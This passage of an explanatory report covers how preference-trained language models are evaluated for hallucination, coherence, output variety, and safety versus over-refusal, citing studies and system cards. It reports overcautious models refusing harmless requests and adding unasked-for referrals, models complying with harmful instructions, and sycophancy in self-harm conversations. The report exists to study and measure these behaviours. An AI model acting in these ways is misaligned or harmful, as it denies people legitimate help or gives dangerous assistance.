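| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.7 | 9 | 30.7% | 77.9% |
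| After DPO | 66.3 | 200 | 45.7% | 76.6% |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 72.4 | 229 | 51.8% | 78.5% |

Most of the rise from 34.7 to 66.3 came from refusals, each of which counts as 100. The average score for the biographies the model did write rose from about 34 to 44, and even that gain may be partly because it could skip obscure people. On a broader test covering 500 people, places, products and other subjects, the model seldom refused, and the share of supported claims hardly changed.

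The improvement still has value, since a refusal is better than a made-up biography and the number of supported claims rose from 4,638 to 5,230 after DPO. But a developer who reported only the FActScore would give readers the impression that the model's factual knowledge had doubled.

### Less hallucination from supervised training alone

If a model learns to make up facts from unsuitable demonstrations, better demonstrations might solve much of the problem without preference training. Becker and colleagues developed a method for this called Recall Rewrite.

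A larger model, GPT-5 mini, splits each example answer into claims and writes five questions about each factual claim. The model to be trained answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions produce an answer that supports it and no more than two produce one that contradicts it. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the example answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. When Qwen 3 was the model to be trained, about 79% of the factual claims remained.

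The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on the original 3,468 examples and another on the rewritten ones. In the biographies, 36.0% of the first model's claims were supported, compared with 56.2% of the second's. The second model also refused 252 times out of 500, compared with 4 for the first, and made about half as many supported claims (2,561 compared with 5,061). These figures imply that the first model made about 9,000 unsupported claims and the second about 2,000.

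Most of the refusals concerned people the ordinary model had made things up about. On a test with questions about invented concepts, the new model refused 66.3% of the unanswerable ones, up from 43.9%. But it also refused more questions it should have answered. In an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 requests, mostly for creative writing. Scores in mathematics and programming changed little.

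Becker and colleagues' results with Recall Rewrite weaken any claim that RLHF is necessary to reduce hallucination. On the broader test, a version of OLMo 3 trained with this method had 82.7% of its claims supported, more than the official version at any stage, including the two after preference training. On biographies, the official final version did better, with 51.8% against 47.3%. The researchers did not test whether preference training would add to the gains from better examples. Both models were small, and the method needs a stronger model to do the rewriting.

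### Reading hallucination rates in system cards

Developers publish hallucination rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) gives results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The reasoning model o3 answered 59% correctly and hallucinated on 33%, while its predecessor o1 answered 47% correctly and hallucinated on 16%. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims, and so made more correct claims and more false ones. o3 scores higher if only correct answers count, but o1 scores higher, by 31 to 26, if each hallucination subtracts one point.

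The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) instead reports the share of claims that contain an error. OpenAI had an AI grader check the claims in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with web search turned on. The share was 65% smaller for GPT-5-thinking than for o3. This is a relative reduction, so it could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 2% to 0.7%. It can't be compared with the PersonQA figures, which count answers to questions rather than claims within longer texts.

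Neither card shows what human feedback contributed, because the models differ in much more than their preference training. For instance, OpenAI trained GPT-5 specifically to browse well and to hallucinate less when answering from memory.

A study would need to compare the same model with and without preference training to attribute a gain in factuality to human feedback. Counting true claims, false claims and refusals separately would show whether the training made the model more accurate or only led it to make fewer claims.

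## Measuring coherence, tone and variety

An accurate answer can be hard to follow, so evaluators usually rate coherence separately from factuality. Readability, logical order, freedom from contradiction and consistency over a long conversation each need their own test. For example, a chatbot may write clear replies but suggest a steak twenty messages after the user mentioned being vegetarian.

### Four ratings from the summarisation study

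Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate summaries of Reddit posts from 1 to 7 on four scales. The instructions gave a question for each scale and described what scores of 1, 4 and 7 meant.

| Scale | Question | Score of 1 | Score of 4 | Score of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | "how coherent is the summary on its own?" | Impossible to understand | Errors or confusing wording make it a little hard to follow | Perfectly clear |
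| Accuracy | Do the facts in the summary match the post? | Entirely wrong or invented | At least one substantial unsupported claim | Nothing wrong or misleading |
| Coverage | Does the summary include the post's important information? | Nothing relevant | At least one important point missing | All the important points |
| Overall quality | How well does the summary represent the post? | Terrible | Acceptable, with much to improve | Excellent |

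Labellers were told to judge coherence more by whether they could understand a summary than by its grammar. A summary with even one unsupported statement, however small, could score at most 5 for accuracy.

The feedback-trained models beat the supervised ones on all four scales, by the most on coverage. The larger feedback-trained model's lead in top ratings, 45% against 20%, was on the overall scale, where models with better coverage also tended to score higher. The models differed less clearly on coherence because all of them scored high. The paper charts the coherence gap but does not state its size. The study is therefore good evidence that human feedback made summaries more complete, but weak evidence that it made them easier to follow.

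Length probably explains part of the gain in coverage, because the feedback-trained models ended up writing the longest summaries allowed, according to OpenAI's post announcing the study, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. The larger feedback-trained model also wrote longer summaries of news articles than the supervised model of the same size, though neither had learned to summarise them. Its summaries averaged 175 characters and an overall score of 5.25, compared with 127 characters and 4.41 for the supervised model.

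### Why coherence scores stop separating models

When most answers are fluent, nearly all of them get the top coherence score. Suppose the top score is 7, and one model gets it on 96% of its answers, another on 90%, and both get 5 on the rest. Their averages, 6.92 and 6.80, look almost the same, but the second model gives a less coherent answer two and a half times as often. Reporting the share of answers below 7 would show this difference, though measuring a rare fault takes a large sample. Hosking and colleagues, for instance, rarely found grammar or spelling errors in the texts they collected in 2023.

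Stiennon and colleagues expected human feedback to be especially useful for long texts, where models trained by imitation can drift into repetitive or meaningless output. Their experiments did not test this, because they aimed for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens.

### Readability, order and contradiction

A formula can measure readability. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

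$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The Flesch-Kincaid formula gives a grade of about 8 to a text that averages 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word. It is useful for comparing a bank's letters with a target reading level, but it doesn't measure meaning, so putting the sentences in random order leaves the grade unchanged.

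Shuffling sentences is a simple way to test whether an evaluation method is sensitive to logical order. Stiennon and colleagues gave their reward models the first three sentences of a post, both in the original order and shuffled. The larger model scored the original order higher 75.5% of the time and the smaller one 68.1%, where chance would give 50%. ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap, barely change when sentences are shuffled.

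The reward models were less reliable on repetition. When a post's title was used as its summary, the larger model scored one copy of the title higher than two copies only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model. Training a language model on the larger model's scores would have done little to discourage repetition. Developers can use pairs like these to test any reward model or AI judge for coherence.

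To find self-contradictions in a long text, an evaluator can split the text into claims and have an entailment model check whether any two conflict. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of claims, and a report with 40 claims has 780 pairs. A checker that wrongly flags 1% of them will raise about eight false alarms, so a person needs to check each flagged pair.

### Long conversations and assigned characters

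A rater who sees one reply cannot tell whether it contradicts something the chatbot wrote an hour earlier. Such faults can be rare in each reply and common in each conversation. If every reply has a 1% chance of contradicting an earlier one, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one contradiction in 50 replies is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 40\%$$

An evaluator can test for this by planting a fact early in the conversation and checking later whether the chatbot takes it into account. The user might mention a nut allergy in the second message, discuss a holiday for 20 messages and then ask for a cake recipe. The evaluator records whether the recipe contains nuts, and repeats the test with different facts and longer gaps.

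Comparing two models this way is awkward because their replies differ, so the conversations diverge. A fixed script of user messages keeps the conditions equal, but a later message may make no sense after an unexpected reply. A separate language model can play the user and respond naturally, but its behaviour adds another source of variation.

An ablation can show whether preference training improves consistency, but an improvement is far from certain. When the reward covers a single answer, as it did for InstructGPT, training does not directly reward the model for staying consistent in later answers. Rewards based on comparisons of longer exchanges could do so.

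Some chatbots also have to stay in character, and Meta measures this in its social chatbots. A rater can read the character's description and mark each reply that breaks it. A harder test is whether the character behaves like a real person who fits that description. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, used real conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to the charity Save the Children. Language models took on the personas of the people being persuaded, while GPT-4.1 did the persuading. The researchers compared the simulated donations with the real ones in 200 test conversations. They also measured readability and found that the simulated donors wrote more complex replies than the real ones. A rater might judge each reply to be clear and not notice that the character sounded wrong.

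### Asking about tone

The right tone depends on the context. A joke that suits a snack brand would be offensive in a letter about a late mortgage payment, so raters need to know which tone to look for. "Which reply sounds more like our shop staff?" is easier to answer consistently than "Which reply has the better tone?", especially if raters first see a few real examples.

General comparisons may give little information about tone. In Stiennon and colleagues' instructions, for example, matching the original post's style was generally the least important quality of a good summary. A developer who wants a particular tone should therefore ask raters about it separately.

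### How to measure variety

Preference training can make individual answers better while making them more alike. Variety within a prompt is how much a model's answers differ when it gets the same request several times. Someone who wants ten names for a café needs this kind of variety. Variety across prompts is how much the answers to different requests differ. It matters to a retailer who doesn't want 5,000 product descriptions to all begin with the same phrase. Variety is a fault in answers to some other requests, such as a question about the safe dose of a medicine.

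Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured both kinds in three ways. The first counts distinct words and phrases, with a correction for length. The second compares meanings. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For $K$ answers with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_K$, the score is

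$$V = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

where the cosine is close to 1 for two texts that mean nearly the same thing. If three advertising slogans have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their average is 0.8 and $V$ is 0.2. The third measure uses an entailment model, and the score rises when sentences from different answers contradict each other and falls when one follows from another.

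The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on the same Reddit data as the 2020 study, then had each model write 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. On the first two measures, the RLHF model's summaries varied much less than the supervised model's within prompts, and the difference was smaller across prompts. On the third measure, the models did not differ meaningfully within or across prompts.

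Choosing the best of 16 supervised summaries with the reward model did not reduce variety across prompts on the first two measures. The reward model alone therefore does not explain the loss of variety after RLHF, and the reinforcement learning must have contributed. Kirk and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, which holds the model closer to the more varied supervised one, but both quality and variety within prompts fell.

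RLHF also had benefits in this study. GPT-4 rated the RLHF model's summaries above the supervised model's, including on news articles, and the RLHF model did much better on instructions with several steps, a format unfamiliar to both. The loss of variety did not show up in the models trained to follow instructions, possibly because the measures work best on short texts and those models gave long answers.

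### Better stories that resemble one another

Stories show the trade-off most clearly. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, with 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. An AI judge preferred stories from the two fully trained versions to the base model's more than 97% of the time. But variety of meaning fell from 0.54 in the base model's stories to about 0.20 in theirs. The estimated effective number of different stories among the 16 also fell, from 6.9 to about 2.6. This number would be 2 if the stories formed two unrelated groups of eight identical ones.

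During the same training, the score for distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80 for one of the trained versions, even though its stories became more alike. A developer who relied only on this score would have reported a large gain in variety.

Some loss of variety is harmless, because wrong answers differ in more ways than right ones. Karouzos and colleagues separated this harmless loss from the rest by looking only at correct answers. Among these, 83% of the narrowing remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems, where most of the missing variety had consisted of mistakes. They also cite work by Shypula and colleagues, who found that preference-trained models could be more varied than others when only high-quality outputs are counted.

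### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the narrowing to the preference data. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have seen before and tend to judge easily read text as truer and better. If raters share this habit, a reward model will learn it. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

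where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a pretrained model, $\epsilon$ is noise, and $\alpha$ measures how much raters favour typical text.

The estimate of $\alpha$ comes from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a public dataset of human ratings. Both answers in a pair had the same correctness rating, so any difference in their helpfulness ratings had to come from something else. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one pretrained model as the reference and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

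Under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best possible model then satisfies

$$p(y\mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a pretrained model can produce three equally good jokes about coffee, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the exponent is 6, and the first joke's probability rises to about 95% after rescaling. The raters' slight preference for familiar text causes this increase, even though they didn't judge the first joke funnier.

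The evidence for the bias is less direct than the formula. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be more predictable, in which case raters who prefer it would be rewarding clarity rather than predictability.

Raters' preferences also cannot explain the loss of variety before preference training begins. When Zhang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models continue poems, variety of meaning was 45.4% for the pretrained model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. More than half of the total loss came from supervised fine-tuning.

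Karouzos and colleagues found that the training data affected the stage at which variety was lost. The "Think" version of Olmo 3 learned from reasoning examples written by two other models, while the "Instruct" version then trained on examples from a wider range of sources. The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's level, averaged over the 15 tasks.

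| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed little variety from the Think version, which had little left by that stage. GPT models judged some of the preference pairs, and the reinforcement learning used rewards that a program could check, so these figures provide little evidence about human taste.

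Other studies attribute more of the loss of variety to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes one in which supervised training preserved variety and DPO reduced it. It also reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A developer who notices a repeated name or plot should search the training examples before blaming the raters.

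### Getting variety back

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The researchers reason that the most typical answer to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, so asking for a range of jokes makes a range the most typical answer.

In one of their examples, a model had to write a story beginning "Without a goodbye,". Asked directly, it wrote three stories in which a woman named Elara vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With the new prompt, it wrote about an email from an old friend, the death of the last star and a disc jockey who collapsed mid-song.

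Across poems, stories and jokes, the method raised measured variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level with direct requests. For Tulu 3 after DPO, poem variety was about 30%, compared with 10.8% for direct requests. Quality stayed similar overall but fell somewhat in smaller models. The researchers also had people rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
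|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, simply asking for a list produced nearly all of the gain. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories.

A model may also be able to describe the variety its answers should have without being able to produce it, as *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports. Such a model could state that a fair coin lands heads half the time, yet answer "heads" almost every time someone asks it to flip one. Asking for the whole range in one reply avoids the problem, but that doesn't help when thousands of customers each ask for a single answer.

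Changing how the model generates text is less promising. Raising the temperature setting makes less probable words more likely to appear, but in *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that answers stayed similar even at high temperatures. They also found that the hidden markers separating the user's turns from the chatbot's contributed to this similarity. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first. Variety stayed low on nearly every task, rising slightly for stories, and accuracy on one set of programming problems fell by 32%.

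Supervised training on more varied sources can restore some of the lost variety. It recovered a median of 40% in the Instruct version of Olmo 3, which started from the narrowed Think model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' outputs were instead more varied than the human texts they were meant to match. Further fine-tuning brought variety closer to that of the human texts, whether the model had started with too little or too much. A retailer could use its own copywriters' descriptions as the target, and measure how much they differ before deciding that the chatbot's are too similar.

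## Measuring safety and unnecessary refusals

A chatbot that declined every request would never give dangerous help, but it would be useless. Evaluators therefore need both the violation rate, which is the share of outputs that break a stated safety policy, and the over-refusal rate, which is the share of acceptable requests that the model declines. They usually measure the violation rate on harmful requests.

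### Why one number misleads

Suppose a chatbot gets 10,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful. It refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 2% of the rest. It therefore refuses 95 harmful requests and 198 acceptable ones, so about two-thirds of its refusals are unnecessary. It also answers five harmful requests. Its overall accuracy is 98%, which is lower than the 99% a chatbot would score by never refusing anything.

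A simple cost formula shows how to weigh the two errors:

$$\text{cost per request} = \pi\, v\, C + (1-\pi)\, o$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $v$ is the violation rate on those requests, and $o$ is the over-refusal rate on the others. $C$ is the number of wrong refusals that would be as bad as one harmful answer. In the example, a change that lowers $v$ by one percentage point and raises $o$ by one point prevents one harmful answer and causes 99 wrong refusals. The change is worth making only if $C$ is above 99, and $C$ is far higher than that for instructions to make a nerve agent but probably lower for a crude joke.

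Developers therefore need both rates for each subject. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports how often a range of models declined prompts in 14 categories of harm. They declined about 95% of prompts about violent crime but only 47% of those seeking specialised advice, a category that includes medicine and law. For the same models, a test with equal numbers of prompts from these two categories would give a refusal rate of 71%, while one with nine violent-crime prompts for every advice prompt would give 90%. The lower rate for advice isn't necessarily a fault, since a careful answer to a medical question can be acceptable.

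### InstructGPT on toxicity and bias

Ouyang and colleagues had their models continue text openings, some of them offensive, from the public dataset RealToxicityPrompts. A program scored the continuations for toxicity, and labellers rated the continuations of 1,729 openings. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction it did no better, and when instructed to be toxic, its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's.

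RLHF had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. Labellers had prioritised helpfulness during training, and OpenAI had not yet trained the model to refuse. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model's greatest limitation was perhaps that it usually did what the user asked, even if this could cause harm.

A developer choosing by toxicity alone would have picked the supervised model, even though its continuations fitted the opening text worst and labellers liked them least.

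To measure bias, the researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as the gender of a pronoun. They calculated how evenly a model divided its probability between the two:

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the first sentence's share of the pair's total probability. An even split gives the maximum of 1 bit, and a split of 80 to 20 gives 0.72. InstructGPT scored about the same as GPT-3. With the instruction to be respectful its score fell, which counts as more bias. However, the score drops whenever a model strongly favours one sentence, whether or not that sentence expresses a stereotype. Ouyang and colleagues thought the instructed models had simply become more certain of their outputs.

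### Training a model to be helpful and harmless

Anthropic trained models directly for both helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with models of up to 52 billion parameters and saw two possible replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which the researchers treated as the rejected one. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons.

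Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and one trained only on harmlessness did worse than chance at picking the more helpful reply. This makes sense because "I can't help with that" is usually the best reply in the harmlessness conversations and the worst in the helpfulness ones. Reward models trained on both sets learned to apply each standard in the right conversations, and larger models handled the mixture better.

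Some of the resulting chatbots were still too cautious, declining mildly sensitive questions or suggesting professional help to people with ordinary complaints. Bai and colleagues attributed this to how they had collected the data. Picking the more harmful of two replies shows a model what to avoid but not how to answer a difficult request thoughtfully, and an evasive reply is nearly always the safer one. Using more helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning reduced the problem. Feedback from ordinary users would discourage refusals, since few people reward a chatbot for refusing their own request.

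### Separate scores for safety

A single reward model has to settle this conflict within one number. Meta instead trained two for its Llama 2 chatbots, one on comparisons of helpfulness and one on comparisons of safety. In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues combined the helpfulness score $R_h$ and the safety score $R_s$ with a simple rule:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is a safety prompt or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

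Suppose someone asks about headache remedies. A sound answer with a safety score of 0.9 and a helpfulness score of 0.8 receives a final score of 0.8. An equally clear answer that recommends a dangerous dose might get a safety score of 0.1, and its final score would then be 0.1, however helpful it seems. On Meta's test data, 89% of the answers the safety threshold flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of all unsafe answers.

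Meta also measured the effect of adding safety data by holding the number of helpfulness examples at about 900,000 and increasing the number of safety examples in steps from zero to about 100,000. Average safety scores rose and helpfulness scores stayed level, although both came from Meta's own reward models.

The drawback was an increase in wrong refusals. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, the share rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one case to eight. On 210 harmless prompts that the researchers wrote to look risky, it rose from 15% to 27%. A developer could therefore report an over-refusal rate of 0.05% or 27% for the same chatbot, depending on the test.

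*Safe RLHF*, by Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), replaces the fixed threshold with a limit that the training itself enforces. Labellers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so a refusal could lose the first comparison and win the second. The researchers trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harm, which gives harmful answers a cost above zero and harmless ones a cost below zero. Training then aims to

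$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le 0$$

The program maximises $R - \lambda C$, the reward minus the weighted cost, and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ during training. The weight rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when the cost drops below it. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a safe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the harmful answer scores higher, at 2 against 1.5. If $\lambda$ is 2, the safe one scores higher, at 3 against −1.

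Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. On their test prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model as more helpful. The starting model had almost no safety training, so it had plenty of room to improve. The training limits average harmfulness, so many very safe answers can offset a few dangerous ones. The study also measured general helpfulness, which is a weaker check than counting refusals of harmless requests.

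Llama 2 and Safe RLHF are good evidence that training on human comparisons can make a chatbot safer if the developer asks people specifically about safety. Training on general preferences, as in InstructGPT, had improved safety much less.

### Written rules and AI feedback

Human safety labels are slow to collect and go out of date when the policy changes. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), replaced them with a short list of written principles. In the first stage, a model answered harmful prompts, criticised its own answers according to a principle drawn from the list, and rewrote them. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, an AI judge compared pairs of answers according to the principles, producing about 183,000 harmlessness comparisons. People still supplied about 135,000 helpfulness comparisons.

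Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than the earlier ones trained on human harmlessness labels, and about as helpful. The new models were also less evasive and tended to explain their objections to a request. But the crowdworkers had been told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, which favoured the new models.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, by Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google, compares human and AI feedback more directly. Human raters judged 88% of replies harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after training on human feedback and 64% after supervised training alone. These figures do not show whether the model trained on AI feedback also refused more harmless requests.

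OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, by Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), measured both errors. The researchers broke their policy down into small statements about an answer, such as "contains a brief apology" or "is judgemental". An AI grader estimated how well each statement fitted, and the program added the results to the ordinary helpfulness reward:

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_h(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i(x,y)$$

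Here $\varphi_i$ is the grader's estimate for statement $i$ and $w_i$ is that statement's weight, which is negative for faults. If an answer has a helpfulness reward of 1.0 and the grader is 90% sure that it is judgemental, a weight of −2 lowers the total to −0.8.

A comparison model trained on human safety labels gave no unsafe answers in the test but wrongly refused about 15% of acceptable requests. The rule-based version made each of these errors about 3% of the time. Mu and colleagues report that unclear instructions had let labellers rely on their own assumptions. For requests about self-harm, some labellers preferred answers that gave a US helpline, which is no use to people in other countries. With rules, the developer can correct such a mistake by editing a sentence, without collecting new labels.

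In these studies, the models learned to be helpful from human comparisons, but explicit rules did more than those comparisons to help them distinguish dangerous requests from ones that only look dangerous. The rule-based methods also rely on human judgment, because people write the rules and check the AI graders.

Part of the improvement does not require preference training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examines the wording of the example answers used to teach refusals. Models trained on answers that gave only a reason for declining answered more harmless but alarming-looking requests than models trained on answers that included a statement of refusal.

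### Rewarding a safe and useful answer

Many requests have no clearly right response. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a post from August 2025, gives the example of someone asking for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person might be planning a celebration, doing a school project or building a bomb. OpenAI's older model o3 gave a detailed technical answer. GPT-5 declined to give specific figures but offered general safety guidance and suggested where to find professional help.

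Earlier safety training had taught models to sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse. For GPT-5, OpenAI judged the answer instead of the request. An answer that breaks the safety policy is penalised according to the seriousness of the breach, and a safe answer earns more the more useful it is. A product captures the idea:

$$r = s \times h$$

where $s$ is safety and $h$ is helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. Full instructions for making an explosive might score 0 × 1 = 0. A flat refusal might score 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and an answer that explains the principles and points to a licensed supplier might score 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. Under this reward, a refusal is better than a dangerous answer but worse than a useful safe one.

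OpenAI reports that the method improved both safety and helpfulness, with the largest gains on requests that could have either harmless or harmful purposes. o3 and GPT-5 differ in many other ways, but OpenAI found the same pattern in controlled experiments comparing the two kinds of safety training. The gain comes from a better-designed reward and a written policy, so it doesn't show that training on people's general preferences makes a model safer.

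Partial answers also complicate the measurement, because they don't fit neatly into either "refused" or "complied". *Refuse without Refusal* therefore uses two AI graders, with a stricter definition of compliance for harmless requests than for harmful ones. A single lenient grader would count a vague, unhelpful reply to a harmless question as a success. When the researchers checked the safety grader on 120 examples, it was right on 118.

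### What the laboratories reported in 2026

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives both rates, based on prompts in seven languages and 16 policy areas. The company ran the tests without the filters it adds for the public. It tested each model first without and then with the system prompt, the standing instructions used on Claude.ai. The harmful shares below are 100% minus the harmless rates Anthropic reports.

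| Model | Harmful answers, model alone | Harmful answers, with system prompt | Over-refusals, model alone | Over-refusals, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's harmful answers by about nine tenths but caused about one wrong refusal per 300 harmless requests. This required no further training, so a buyer who compares two products may be comparing their system prompts rather than their training.

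The harmful answers were often borderline. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to give an injection dose for an illegal drug but then described how to inject more safely. Anthropic's graders deliberately counted such replies as failures, though some doctors would call them harm reduction. A stricter or looser policy would change the rate of harmful answers even if the model stayed the same.

Fable 5.1 did much worse in longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gave a harmless answer to 99.3% of single messages, but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of simulated conversations, give or take 14 points. With the system prompt, that rose to 94%. The conversation test applies a more demanding standard, so length doesn't explain the whole drop. Reviewers noticed, for example, that the model sometimes agreed that self-harm can bring relief while urging the person to seek help. Such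 sycophancy can itself be a safety problem.

Newer models do not always improve on both measures. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model compared, but refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic had found the opposite pattern with Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious coding requests more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but turned down more legitimate ones.

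OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both harmful and harmless requests. OpenAI built its main safety test from real conversations in which its existing models had not yet given ideal responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Such a test also tends to make a new model look better than it is by comparison. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 1% of conversations, but mostly different ones. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one close to 100%.

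As with the hallucination rates in system cards, neither company's figures isolate the effect of human feedback.

### What outside testers found

Some independent tests have found little connection between how often models refuse harmless requests and how often they comply with harmful ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.03 between the two rates across 21 models. Llama-3-8B complied with only 0.30% of harmful requests but refused 11.12% of harmless ones, including a request for a website about debatable topics. Airavata refused 40.70% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones.

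*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a similarly weak correlation of −0.10 across 72 models that controlled a simulated care robot. The models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average, and 44 of them refused less than 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%.

These correlations show that a cautious model is not necessarily a safe one, but the trade-off may still exist. Models differ greatly in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and those differences can hide the trade-off within each model. Meta's tests of Llama 2 on borderline prompts revealed it because they varied only the amount of safety data.

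Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the rates at which models refuse harmful and harmless requests, giving more weight to refusing harmful ones. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, which avoids disputes about where to draw the line but leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy. Artificial Analysis tested commercial models through their makers' own services, and models with downloadable weights without any separate safety filters. These conditions match what a determined user could do with each model, but a difference between two scores may come from a filter rather than from training.

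Filters can also greatly affect how often a chatbot refuses requests. In Anthropic's test of the model alone, Claude Fable 5 refused just 0.01% of harmless prompts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that filters in the public version pass some requests, including some harmless ones, to an older model, and that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports far more refusals on technical questions. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, and the testing company Vals AI saw it refuse nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. A biology teacher should therefore test the public version with biology questions before relying on any general figure.

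The rates can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows models over time with 542 expert-written biology prompts that range from harmless questions to the most dangerous topics. Most scores stayed level between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

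SecureBio also tested OpenAI's newest model before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with its filters switched off, rarely refused the requests in one biosecurity test. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. With the filters on, every version refused all the requests, so testing only the finished product would not have revealed the weakness in the model's own training.

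### Refusals under pressure and after further training

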